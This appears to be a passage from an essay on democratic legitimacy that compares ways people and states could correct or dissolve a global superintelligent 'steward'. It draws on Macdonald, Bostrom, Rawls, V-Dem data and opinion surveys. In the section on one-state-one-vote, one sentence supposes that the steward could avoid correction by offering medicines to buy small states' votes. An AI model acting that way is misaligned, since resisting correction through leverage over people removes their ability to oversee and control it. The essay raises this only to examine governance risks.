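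This would give the keyless states a joint veto over corrections. They could use it to stop the nine keyholders from draining the delta, but it would not help villagers whom the original water rule had already left without water.

Reserved votes fit the all-subjected principle moderately well when a decision covers the whole world, because every country's people live under the steward's law. They fit the all-affected principle badly in the river case, where Iceland would get a vote and the basin would get no extra weight. They also give people a say only through their governments, so the ruler of the keyless autocracy would cast her country's votes. The stateless man would fare worst. If officials count residents, his presence would slightly increase the votes of the government that refuses to recognise him.

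#### Representatives of affected groups

The political theorist Terry Macdonald would let people choose representatives according to what affects them, whichever country they live in. *Citizens or stakeholders* (Macdonald 2011) bases this "stakeholder" democracy on a version of the all-affected principle, but her test for which power is *public*, and so needs democratic control, is closer to the all-subjected principle. *We the stakeholders* (Brandi 2009), a review of her earlier book, explains that power is public when it constrains the autonomy of a group of people in problematic ways. A farmer under a quota and a fishing village that loses its water could both be constrained in this way, so the model satisfies both principles fairly well.

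People can authorise these representatives without an election, by defining their task and giving them the means to carry it out. They can hold the representatives to account by monitoring what they do and, if necessary, taking those means away. A federation of fishing communities in several countries might represent the delta's residents in this way, including those with no passport.

Erman and Furendal set a stricter test, in which a chain of legitimacy must run from voters to the representatives. An organisation can meet this test without holding its own elections. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply the laws of war. A river treaty could give the fishing federation a similar mandate. But governments delegate these mandates, and no government is accountable to the stateless man. He needs either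 Macdonald's looser test or an election in which people along the river can vote regardless of citizenship.

Money is a problem for the looser test. Brandi points out that organisations which depend on donors may follow the donors' wishes, and that some closed during the financial crisis because they lost their funding. Those closures did not show whether the people the organisations represented still wanted them. Educated and well-connected groups would also find it easier to be heard, whereas an election gives everybody an equal vote.

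Representatives of upstream farmers and downstream fishers may also never agree. Macdonald accepts that such deadlocks could keep her model from working on its own, and would let states settle them by voting. The stateless man would then lose his representation when the conflict became serious.

Macdonald later argued in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* that affected people are owed power and not just consideration, though only in institutions that can advance their interests. A company that "consults" a village may be unable or unwilling to fix the village's environmental problems, so the villagers might do better to campaign for a regulator. People under a steward would often lack such an alternative. If only the key states can change the water rule, the villagers have no other institution to turn to.

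Macdonald also counts everyday behaviour, such as dragging one's feet or pretending to comply, as a way people shape institutions. In an ordinary irrigation district, farmers who think a quota is unfair can open the gates at night, and if enough do, officials may have to change it. A steward that watches every gate would end this kind of influence, so formal representation would matter more than it does now.

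#### Shares for sale

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies build AGI and that people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. He intends this arrangement for the period before full superintelligence, but a steward's founders could copy it.

In his example, a single company sells shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company might restrict the other two kinds to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allocate the 1,000-vote shares to key parties as founder shares. Governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

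Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence under worldwide share ownership, but points out that if the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8 per cent of humanity would have no share. He compares the inequality of the two models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. A project that only Americans controlled, with equal shares for each of them, scores about 0.96. Worldwide share ownership is slightly less unequal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

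The comparison works better for profits than for control. Suppose 1 per cent of the shares carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one each. The holders of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes, so control could be much more unequal than ownership.

MacAskill's plan also does better on Bostrom's own measure, the Gini coefficient. If countries bought all of the 23 per cent, and each group's votes were spread evenly over its people, the coefficient would be about 0.6. If companies bought it all, the coefficient would be about 0.8. But the coefficient doesn't show who would win a vote, and at 0.6 the founders could still outvote everyone else on every major decision.

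Selling shares satisfies neither principle, because how many votes people get would depend on their wealth. A rich investor far from the river could have more say over it than everyone who drinks from it. But buying a share is one of the few ways the woman in the keyless autocracy could get a vote that her ruler didn't cast for her, if he let her invest abroad and the company didn't exclude her. The stateless man may not even be able to open a bank account. Bostrom suggests that charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them and let those people decide how to use the votes. That would help, but it is much like Macdonald's proposal, except that someone has to pay for people to take part.

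#### A right to put the question

People without keys could also have a right to make the nine key states vote. If enough of those affected or bound by a water rule signed a petition, the key states would have to decide by a fixed date whether to change the rule, and publish their reasons.

The number of signatures needed would determine who could use this right. One per cent of the world's five billion adults is 50 million people, the entire adult population of the river basin in the earlier example, so the basin's residents could not realistically meet that threshold. One per cent of the basin's own adults is 500,000, which might be manageable, although a few fishing villages could still fall short. A better rule might also accept a petition from most of the people in any community that stood to lose its drinking water.

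The date of the vote matters too, because a vote next spring can't help a farmer whose crops need water in July. The steward could suspend a new rule until the key states had voted, but then upstream farmers could use petitions to delay a rule that the delta urgently needed. Automatic suspension should probably apply only where the rule would do irreversible damage, such as killing an orchard.

The key states might still refuse every request. A right to contest their refusal would let people ask an independent tribunal whether the states had ignored evidence or broken the steward's founding treaty. The tribunal could send the decision back to the states without deciding for them. There are partial models for this. Macdonald suggests that states could open their courts' grievance procedures to non-citizens, and she mentions a World Bank Group ombudsman as one participant in disputes between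 palm oil companies and local communities. Bostrom notes that foreign governments could sue in American courts if an AGI company had a legal duty to benefit the public and neglected it. Only Macdonald's suggestion would help people whose governments wouldn't sue for them.

This right partly satisfies both principles because it can cover both the patient who depends on a drug and the farmer who must obey a quota. It could also cover the stateless man if it depended on living by the river rather than on citizenship. The woman in the autocracy could use it only if she could sign in secret. All of them would still depend on the nine to make the decision.

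#### What the four people would get

| Arrangement | Citizen of a key state | Citizen of a keyless democracy | Citizen of a keyless autocracy | Stateless man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship | Keeps her full share | Consideration | Consideration | Consideration |
| Reserved votes | A slightly smaller share | A small share, through a government he helps elect | A small share, which her ruler controls | Nothing |
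| Representatives of affected groups | A voice on what affects her | A voice on what affects him | A voice, if she can speak safely | A voice, until states settle a deadlock |
| Shares for sale | What she can afford | What he can afford | What she can afford, if her ruler and the company allow it | Nothing, unless a charity buys for him |
| Right to put the question | Must see her government answer petitions | Can force a vote | Can force a vote, if she can sign in secret | Can force a vote, if residence is enough |

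Some of these arrangements would work better together. Villagers with a right to put the question could get a bad water rule onto the agenda, and reserved votes might then help them win. Suppose the correction counted as a major decision under MacAskill's plan, and six founders, including the United States, supported it. If the smaller founders had equal shares, the six would hold about 61 per cent of the votes and would need roughly five more percentage points from the rest of the world. India could provide one of those points from its reserved shares, so the villagers' representatives would have good reason to lobby the Indian government in the weeks before the vote.

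## Whether states may vote for their people

India's votes might save the villages, but the villagers would have to persuade a government to cast them. Most international organisations work this way. The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 member states one vote, and Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* describes the UN as "effectively a club of governments", with no role for parliaments or for the public. A steward's founders could copy this arrangement and give every state a key. Nobody would then live in a keyless state, but most people's say would still depend on an argument that diplomats tend to take for granted:

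1. Each people is entitled to govern itself, and it does so through its state.
2. A state's government speaks for its people.
3. States are equals, whatever their size.
4. So each state should cast one vote on correcting or dissolving the steward.

The first two premises are enough to justify letting governments vote. Premise 3 is needed only to make their votes equal.

### Rawls, Pettit and Christiano

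John Rawls gave the best-known philosophical defence of the equality of peoples in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He had earlier asked what principles people would choose for their own society if they did not know their place in it. He then repeated the thought experiment with representatives of peoples, who did not know how large, rich or strong their people was. He thought they would agree to treat all peoples as free, independent and equal. Like Kant, he rejected a world government, which he expected to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

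A representative who might be speaking for Iceland has good reason not to let India decide everything. But the result depends on whom the representatives stand for. If each stood for one *person* of unknown nationality, she would be more than 3,000 times as likely to be speaking for an Indian as for an Icelander, and she would be very unlikely to give the two countries equal votes. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, among others, have raised this kind of objection against Rawls.

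Rawls also deliberately wrote about peoples rather than states. He gave equal standing to liberal democracies and what he called "decent" peoples, whose governments may be undemocratic but respect basic human rights and consult every group in society. He denied it to governments that abuse their own citizens. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't justify giving a vote to every government in the General Assembly.

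Philip Pettit reached a similar position from his idea that a free person has no master. In a 2010 essay, *A Republican Law of Peoples*, he argued that people act together through their state if it is *effective* (able to provide for them) and *representative* (controlled by them). A foreign power that dominates such a state therefore dominates everyone in it. He hoped that international agencies and alliances of weaker states could prevent this without a world state. But if a state oppresses its people, protecting its independence may only protect its power over them.

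*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) discusses Thomas Christiano's model of a *Fair Democratic Association*, in which states make international law by negotiating free and fair agreements. Christiano thinks this protects permanent minorities better than a world parliament would, because a state can refuse a deal it dislikes.

Lefkowitz argues that this freedom to refuse is the real advantage of the model. If people can treat each other justly by limiting their dealings, they have no duty to submit to common rules. He presents this as the converse of Kant's view that people who cannot avoid each other must live under a common legal order. He thinks today's states can mostly keep enough distance from each other, though climate policy may be one of very few matters in which everyone has a significant and roughly equal stake.

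Christiano's argument supports letting states decide whether to *create* a global steward much better than it supports letting them decide how to correct one, because no state could refuse the steward's rulings. Once the steward governs everybody, people already live under a common legal order and need a fair way to change its rules.

### Autocracies

Premise 2 is plainly doubtful where people cannot choose or remove their government. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject the view that state consent is enough to make an international body legitimate, because many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights.

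Most of humanity now lives in such states, or in states whose elections are too flawed to count as democratic. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg, measures democracy around the world using ratings from scholars and other experts. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), puts 74 per cent of the world's population, or about 6 billion people, under autocracy at the end of 2025, up from 50 per cent in 2005. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies.

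India accounts for a large part of this change. Its 1.4 billion people make up most of the fall in the number of people with democratic rights, which Our World in Data puts at 3.9 billion in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025. If V-Dem still counted India as a democracy, the share of humanity under autocracy would be about 56 per cent. Yet Indian voters deprived the governing party of its majority in 2024, so they evidently have some control over who speaks for them. Nord and colleagues place only 28 per cent of humanity in *closed* autocracies. Another 46 per cent live in countries like India, where several parties compete but V-Dem considers the elections or the freedoms around them inadequate.

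The woman in the keyless autocracy might still benefit from her ruler's vote. He needs food for the cities, so he might oppose a water rule that would ruin the harvest. But suppose the steward sends medicine to a province that the ruler wants to punish for rebelling. He would vote to change the medicine rule, and his vote would officially count as the province's own.

Democratic governments don't speak for everyone either. Lefkowitz notes that negotiations between democracies may present only the views of each country's majority, while a global democracy could give more of a voice to people in the minority at home. Still, unlike the woman in the autocracy, those people have a chance of winning the next election.

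### Stateless people and disputed states

Stateless people have no government to speak for them. The UN refugee agency counted about 4.4 million of them at the end of 2024 and thinks the true number is much higher. A government could claim to vote for everyone living in its territory, but its vote may not represent the stateless people there. Myanmar, for example, denies most Rohingya citizenship, and in 2017 its army drove some 700,000 of them into Bangladesh, so it would be perverse to treat Myanmar's vote as theirs.

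Other people have a government with no vote at the UN. Taiwan's 23 million people elect their own leaders, but since 1971 the UN has recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative. If UN members had the power to correct the steward, a government that nobody in Taiwan elected would claim to vote for them. More than 150 countries recognise a Palestinian state, which can speak at the UN but cannot vote. Perhaps 30 million Kurds, who live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, have no state.

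Two governments may also claim one seat. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the overthrown government's ambassador kept the country's UN seat for years. Somebody has to settle such disputes before any vote on the steward, and whoever does so chooses part of the electorate, so the boundary problem arises for governments as it does for individual voters.

### Letting only democracies vote

The founders might respond by letting only democracies vote. In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar say they would be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over an AGI project. The argument for excluding autocracies is that an autocrat's vote never belonged to his people, so they lose nothing if it is taken away.

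However, excluding autocracies would mean denying people a say in the world on the grounds that their rulers deny them one at home. On V-Dem's figures, governments representing 26 per cent of humanity would make decisions for the other 74 per cent.

The objection is strongest when rulers and subjects want the same thing. A ruler worried about drought would at least have argued against draining the river. If the democracies exclude him without replacing him, his people go from having a bad representative to having none. They would have less reason to complain if the democracies reserved the country's votes for representatives whom its people could choose freely, including people in exile. But exiles often differ from those who stayed, so they would make poor permanent substitutes.

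Somebody would also have to decide which countries are democracies. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to V-Dem's democracy ratings. They can do so fairly freely because no government's military or economic future depends on the result. That would change if the ratings determined who could reprogram a superintelligence. Reclassifying India would give or deny representation to 18 per cent of humanity.

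A stricter test would admit only liberal democracies, which have effective checks on the executive as well as fair elections. Only 7 per cent of people live in a liberal democracy. The test would exclude some of the likeliest founders, including the United States, which Nord and colleagues report is no longer a liberal democracy.

### The arithmetic of one state, one vote

Premise 3 gives every state an equal vote, regardless of population. A two-thirds majority of the 193 members is 129. By UN estimates for 2025, the 129 least populous members, from Chile down to Tuvalu, have about 720 million people between them, and they could outvote the other 64, which have about 7.5 billion.

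| What a group of states wants to do | Votes needed | Fewest people they could represent | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a correction by simple majority | 97 | 280 million | 3.4% |
| Pass it by a two-thirds majority | 129 | 720 million | 8.7% |
| Block a two-thirds majority | 65 | 77 million | 0.9% |

Even these figures hold only if each government represents its whole population. If each of the 129 governments had the support of just over half its people, a little more than 4 per cent of humanity could carry a two-thirds vote.

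The small states are unlikely to vote together like this, since they include Cuba, Israel, Somalia and Switzerland. Vote-buying is a more realistic danger. Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to win small countries' votes in the International Whaling Commission. A steward trying to avoid correction could offer medicines in the same way, and it would need the votes of only 65 governments, whose countries together have fewer people than Germany.

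*Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) points out that there were 50,000 Indians for every citizen of Palau, a Pacific island state, although each country had one vote in the UN. India's population has grown since then, and the ratio is now above 80,000. In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Hadshar say that if every country had an equal vote, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

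That number seems too high. The United States has about 347 million people, so a country needs fewer than 3.5 million to have 100 times the American voting power per person. Only 63 UN members are that small, the largest being Uruguay. Greece, the hundredth-smallest member, has only about 35 times the American voting power per person. MacAskill and Hadshar may have counted territories such as Bermuda and Greenland, which appear in the UN's population tables and would bring the total to just over 100 but have no UN vote. The correction doesn't affect their main point, because 63 states are still about a third of the membership.

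#### Protecting small peoples

Defenders can reply that equal votes protect small peoples from large ones. If votes followed population, seven countries would hold more than half, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have practically none. Yet Tuvaluans have as much to lose as anyone if a ruling makes their islands uninhabitable.

This is a good reason to protect Tuvalu, but one vote in 193 gives it very little protection. It would be safer with a veto over rulings about its own territory, or with a rule that no correction may make a country uninhabitable. Equal votes also help only small peoples who have a state, so Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, would have a vote and the Kurds would not.

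The value of equal votes also depends on what the votes can decide. Schwartzberg (2004) describes the General Assembly as "essentially powerless" and proposes letting it make binding decisions on some carefully defined matters in exchange for no longer giving every country the same vote. Equal votes are easier to tolerate now because the Assembly can seldom force anyone to do anything, whereas a vote to correct the steward would change rules that the steward enforces everywhere.

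In practice, though, organisations that abandon equal votes often favour wealth over population. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, for example, weight votes largely by economic size or shares of capital (Forethought, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, 2026). *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026), a study of more than 60 international organisations since 1920, found that where votes have a fixed price, richer countries accumulate more of them because the price is lower relative to their GDP. A small, poor country might therefore prefer equal votes to the system most likely to replace them.

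### Demoicracy

A voting rule can count both peoples and persons. The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis describes the European Union as a *demoicracy* in the making (from *demoi*, Greek for "peoples"), meaning a union of peoples "who govern together but not as one". These peoples make many decisions together and have a legitimate interest in how the others govern, but they do not have to merge into a single people.

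The EU's main voting rule for national governments reflects this idea fairly well. Forethought explains that a measure usually needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, which must together contain 65 per cent of the EU's population. *Reconciling Power and Equality* recommends a similar method, voting "by count and account", with one majority by number of members and another by weight.

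A worldwide version of the EU rule would require 107 states with 65 per cent of the people to approve a correction. The 129 smallest states could no longer pass one alone, and neither could a few of the largest. However, India and China contain just over 35 per cent of the people in UN member states, so together they could block any correction. The EU guards against this by requiring at least four countries to block a measure, and a steward's constitution would need a similar rule.

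A more serious problem is that the EU admits only democracies. If governments cast the votes, weighting them by population gives autocracies more power. The countries V-Dem counts as autocracies would have about 51 per cent of the votes with one vote per country, but 74 per cent with votes weighted by population. China's government would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people, none of whom could remove it. So solving the problem with premise 3 makes the problem with premise 2 worse, unless people can vote for themselves.

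### A directly elected assembly

For this reason, some reformers want a directly elected world assembly alongside a chamber of states. A correction might then need a majority in both chambers. The chamber of states would protect small peoples, so seats in the assembly could follow population closely, though not exactly. About 100 UN members have fewer than 10 million people, and giving each its own seat would require either a very large assembly or some unequal votes. The European Parliament accepts unequal votes. Malta has six seats for about half a million people, and Germany has 96 for about 84 million.

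Such an assembly could register voters by where they live rather than by passport, which would give the stateless man the same vote as his neighbours. It would help the woman in the autocracy only if she could vote freely. If her ruler refused to hold an election, the assembly could leave her country's seats empty, which would again leave her without a say, or accept his nominees, which would give him more power. It might instead choose members by lot from her country's citizens, though he could still threaten their families. In countries where elections are flawed but competitive, an opposition party could probably win some seats, so many people would get a representative their government had not chosen.

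A second chamber also makes corrections harder to pass, which may be a useful safeguard when the vote is on dissolution. But if the steward were doing serious harm, waiting for both chambers would be dangerous, so either one alone might have the power to order a short pause.

### State voting as a provisional arrangement

Nobody could organise a world election quickly. If the steward already existed, people might accept state voting for a while as better than no control over it. Buchanan and Keohane offer a standard for judging such an arrangement that is more demanding than the consent of states but less demanding than world democracy, which they consider unrealistic. They argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress towards it.

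Buchanan and Keohane's standard gives weight to the continuing consent of democratic states. They also consider whether an institution respects the most basic human rights, does more good than the feasible alternatives, and keeps to its own procedures and stated goals. Outsiders must have enough information to check all this and to challenge the goals themselves. Buchanan and Keohane present the standard as suitable only "for the time being".

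State voting over a steward might pass this test if outsiders could inspect the steward's rulings and contest them. But Buchanan and Keohane designed the test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which generally have no coercive power of their own and need states' consent for major actions. This is part of why they consider the stricter standards philosophers apply to states too strong for such bodies. A steward that closes sluice gates on unwilling farmers is much more like a state, so it should meet a standard closer to the one for states. Their test might be enough for a steward that only counted warheads.

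A provisional arrangement can also last indefinitely. The UN Charter put a proposal for a conference to review its terms on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955. The Assembly agreed in principle to hold one at an appropriate time, but it never has, and any amendment to the Charter still needs the approval of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired MacAskill's plan, later improved its voting rule. Under its interim agreement of 1964, substantive decisions required the American votes plus a small share of the others. The permanent agreement that replaced it in 1973 required two-thirds of the votes, with no special rule for the United States.

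The default if the talks fail may matter more than the date. States that benefit from the interim rule have a strong reason to delay if it stays in force until they agree on a new one. They would have less reason to delay if the interim rule expired automatically and control passed to an elected assembly whose rules the founders had already settled.

### Surveys on world government

Opponents of stronger world institutions often say that the public would never accept them. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested this claim by surveying 42,469 people in 17 countries, home to 54 per cent of the world's population. Within each country, they randomly assigned people to be asked about one of four versions of a world government. One version was described only as a "world government". Another would represent people through elections or other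 forms of participation, a third would deal with global issues and leave the rest to national governments, and the fourth would do both. People answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

| Proposal | Support, each country counted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| World government, with no details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
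| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

The top row illustrates the dispute over equal votes. The same answers produce a majority against world government if every country counts equally, and a majority in favour if every person does.

The United States was the only country where a majority, 55 per cent, opposed the democratic and limited version. Even in Russia, 56 per cent supported it. Support averaged about 74 per cent in the countries that are partly free or not free, compared with 64 per cent in the free ones. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people with fewer freedoms may hope to gain more of them from a world government.

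The population-weighted figures are less reliable than they look. India and China supply about two-thirds of the weight, but only 2,297 people in those countries took part, or roughly 570 for each version of the question. They answered online, and the researchers set no education quota in either country, so poor farmers were probably underrepresented.

#### Reforming the United Nations

In another experiment, reported in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera studied how people would redesign the UN. They used a *conjoint* design, a method from market research in which people choose between products that differ in several features at once. Researchers compare many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. In 2019 the team showed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States pairs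 of imaginary UNs that differed in nine ways, including how members would choose delegates and whether decisions would be binding.

The researchers report in Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* that people in all six countries most disliked the idea that decisions should bind only the states that accept them. On average, they supported binding decisions on important economic and environmental matters as well as on peace and security. They also preferred adding a second chamber over leaving all decisions to representatives of national executives. According to The Conversation's *Calls by Zelensky and Biden for UN reform are supported by people*, they clearly favoured a directly elected chamber over one made up of national parliamentarians.

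People were less generous when their own country stood to lose power. Those in China, Russia and the United States tended to want their governments to keep their Security Council vetoes, while those in the other three countries were significantly less keen on these vetoes. Both groups were willing to give vetoes to other major countries.

#### Public support and legitimacy

Like Pew's figures on rule by experts, these surveys are evidence of what people would accept, not of who has the right to rule. They do weaken one defence of state voting, that the public wants nothing more ambitious. But neither survey mentioned a superintelligence, and people who favour an elected world government might still oppose an AI that enforces that government's laws.

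If 72 per cent of people approved of a steward, the others could still ask why that majority may decide for them, especially if most of them lived in one country.

Still, the preference for elected delegates matters for premise 2, because a government's claim to speak for its people rests largely on the idea that they have authorised it to. When offered the choice, many people in these six countries wanted to elect someone else to speak for them alongside their government. A government that wants to cast its people's only vote on the steward should at least have to ask them first.
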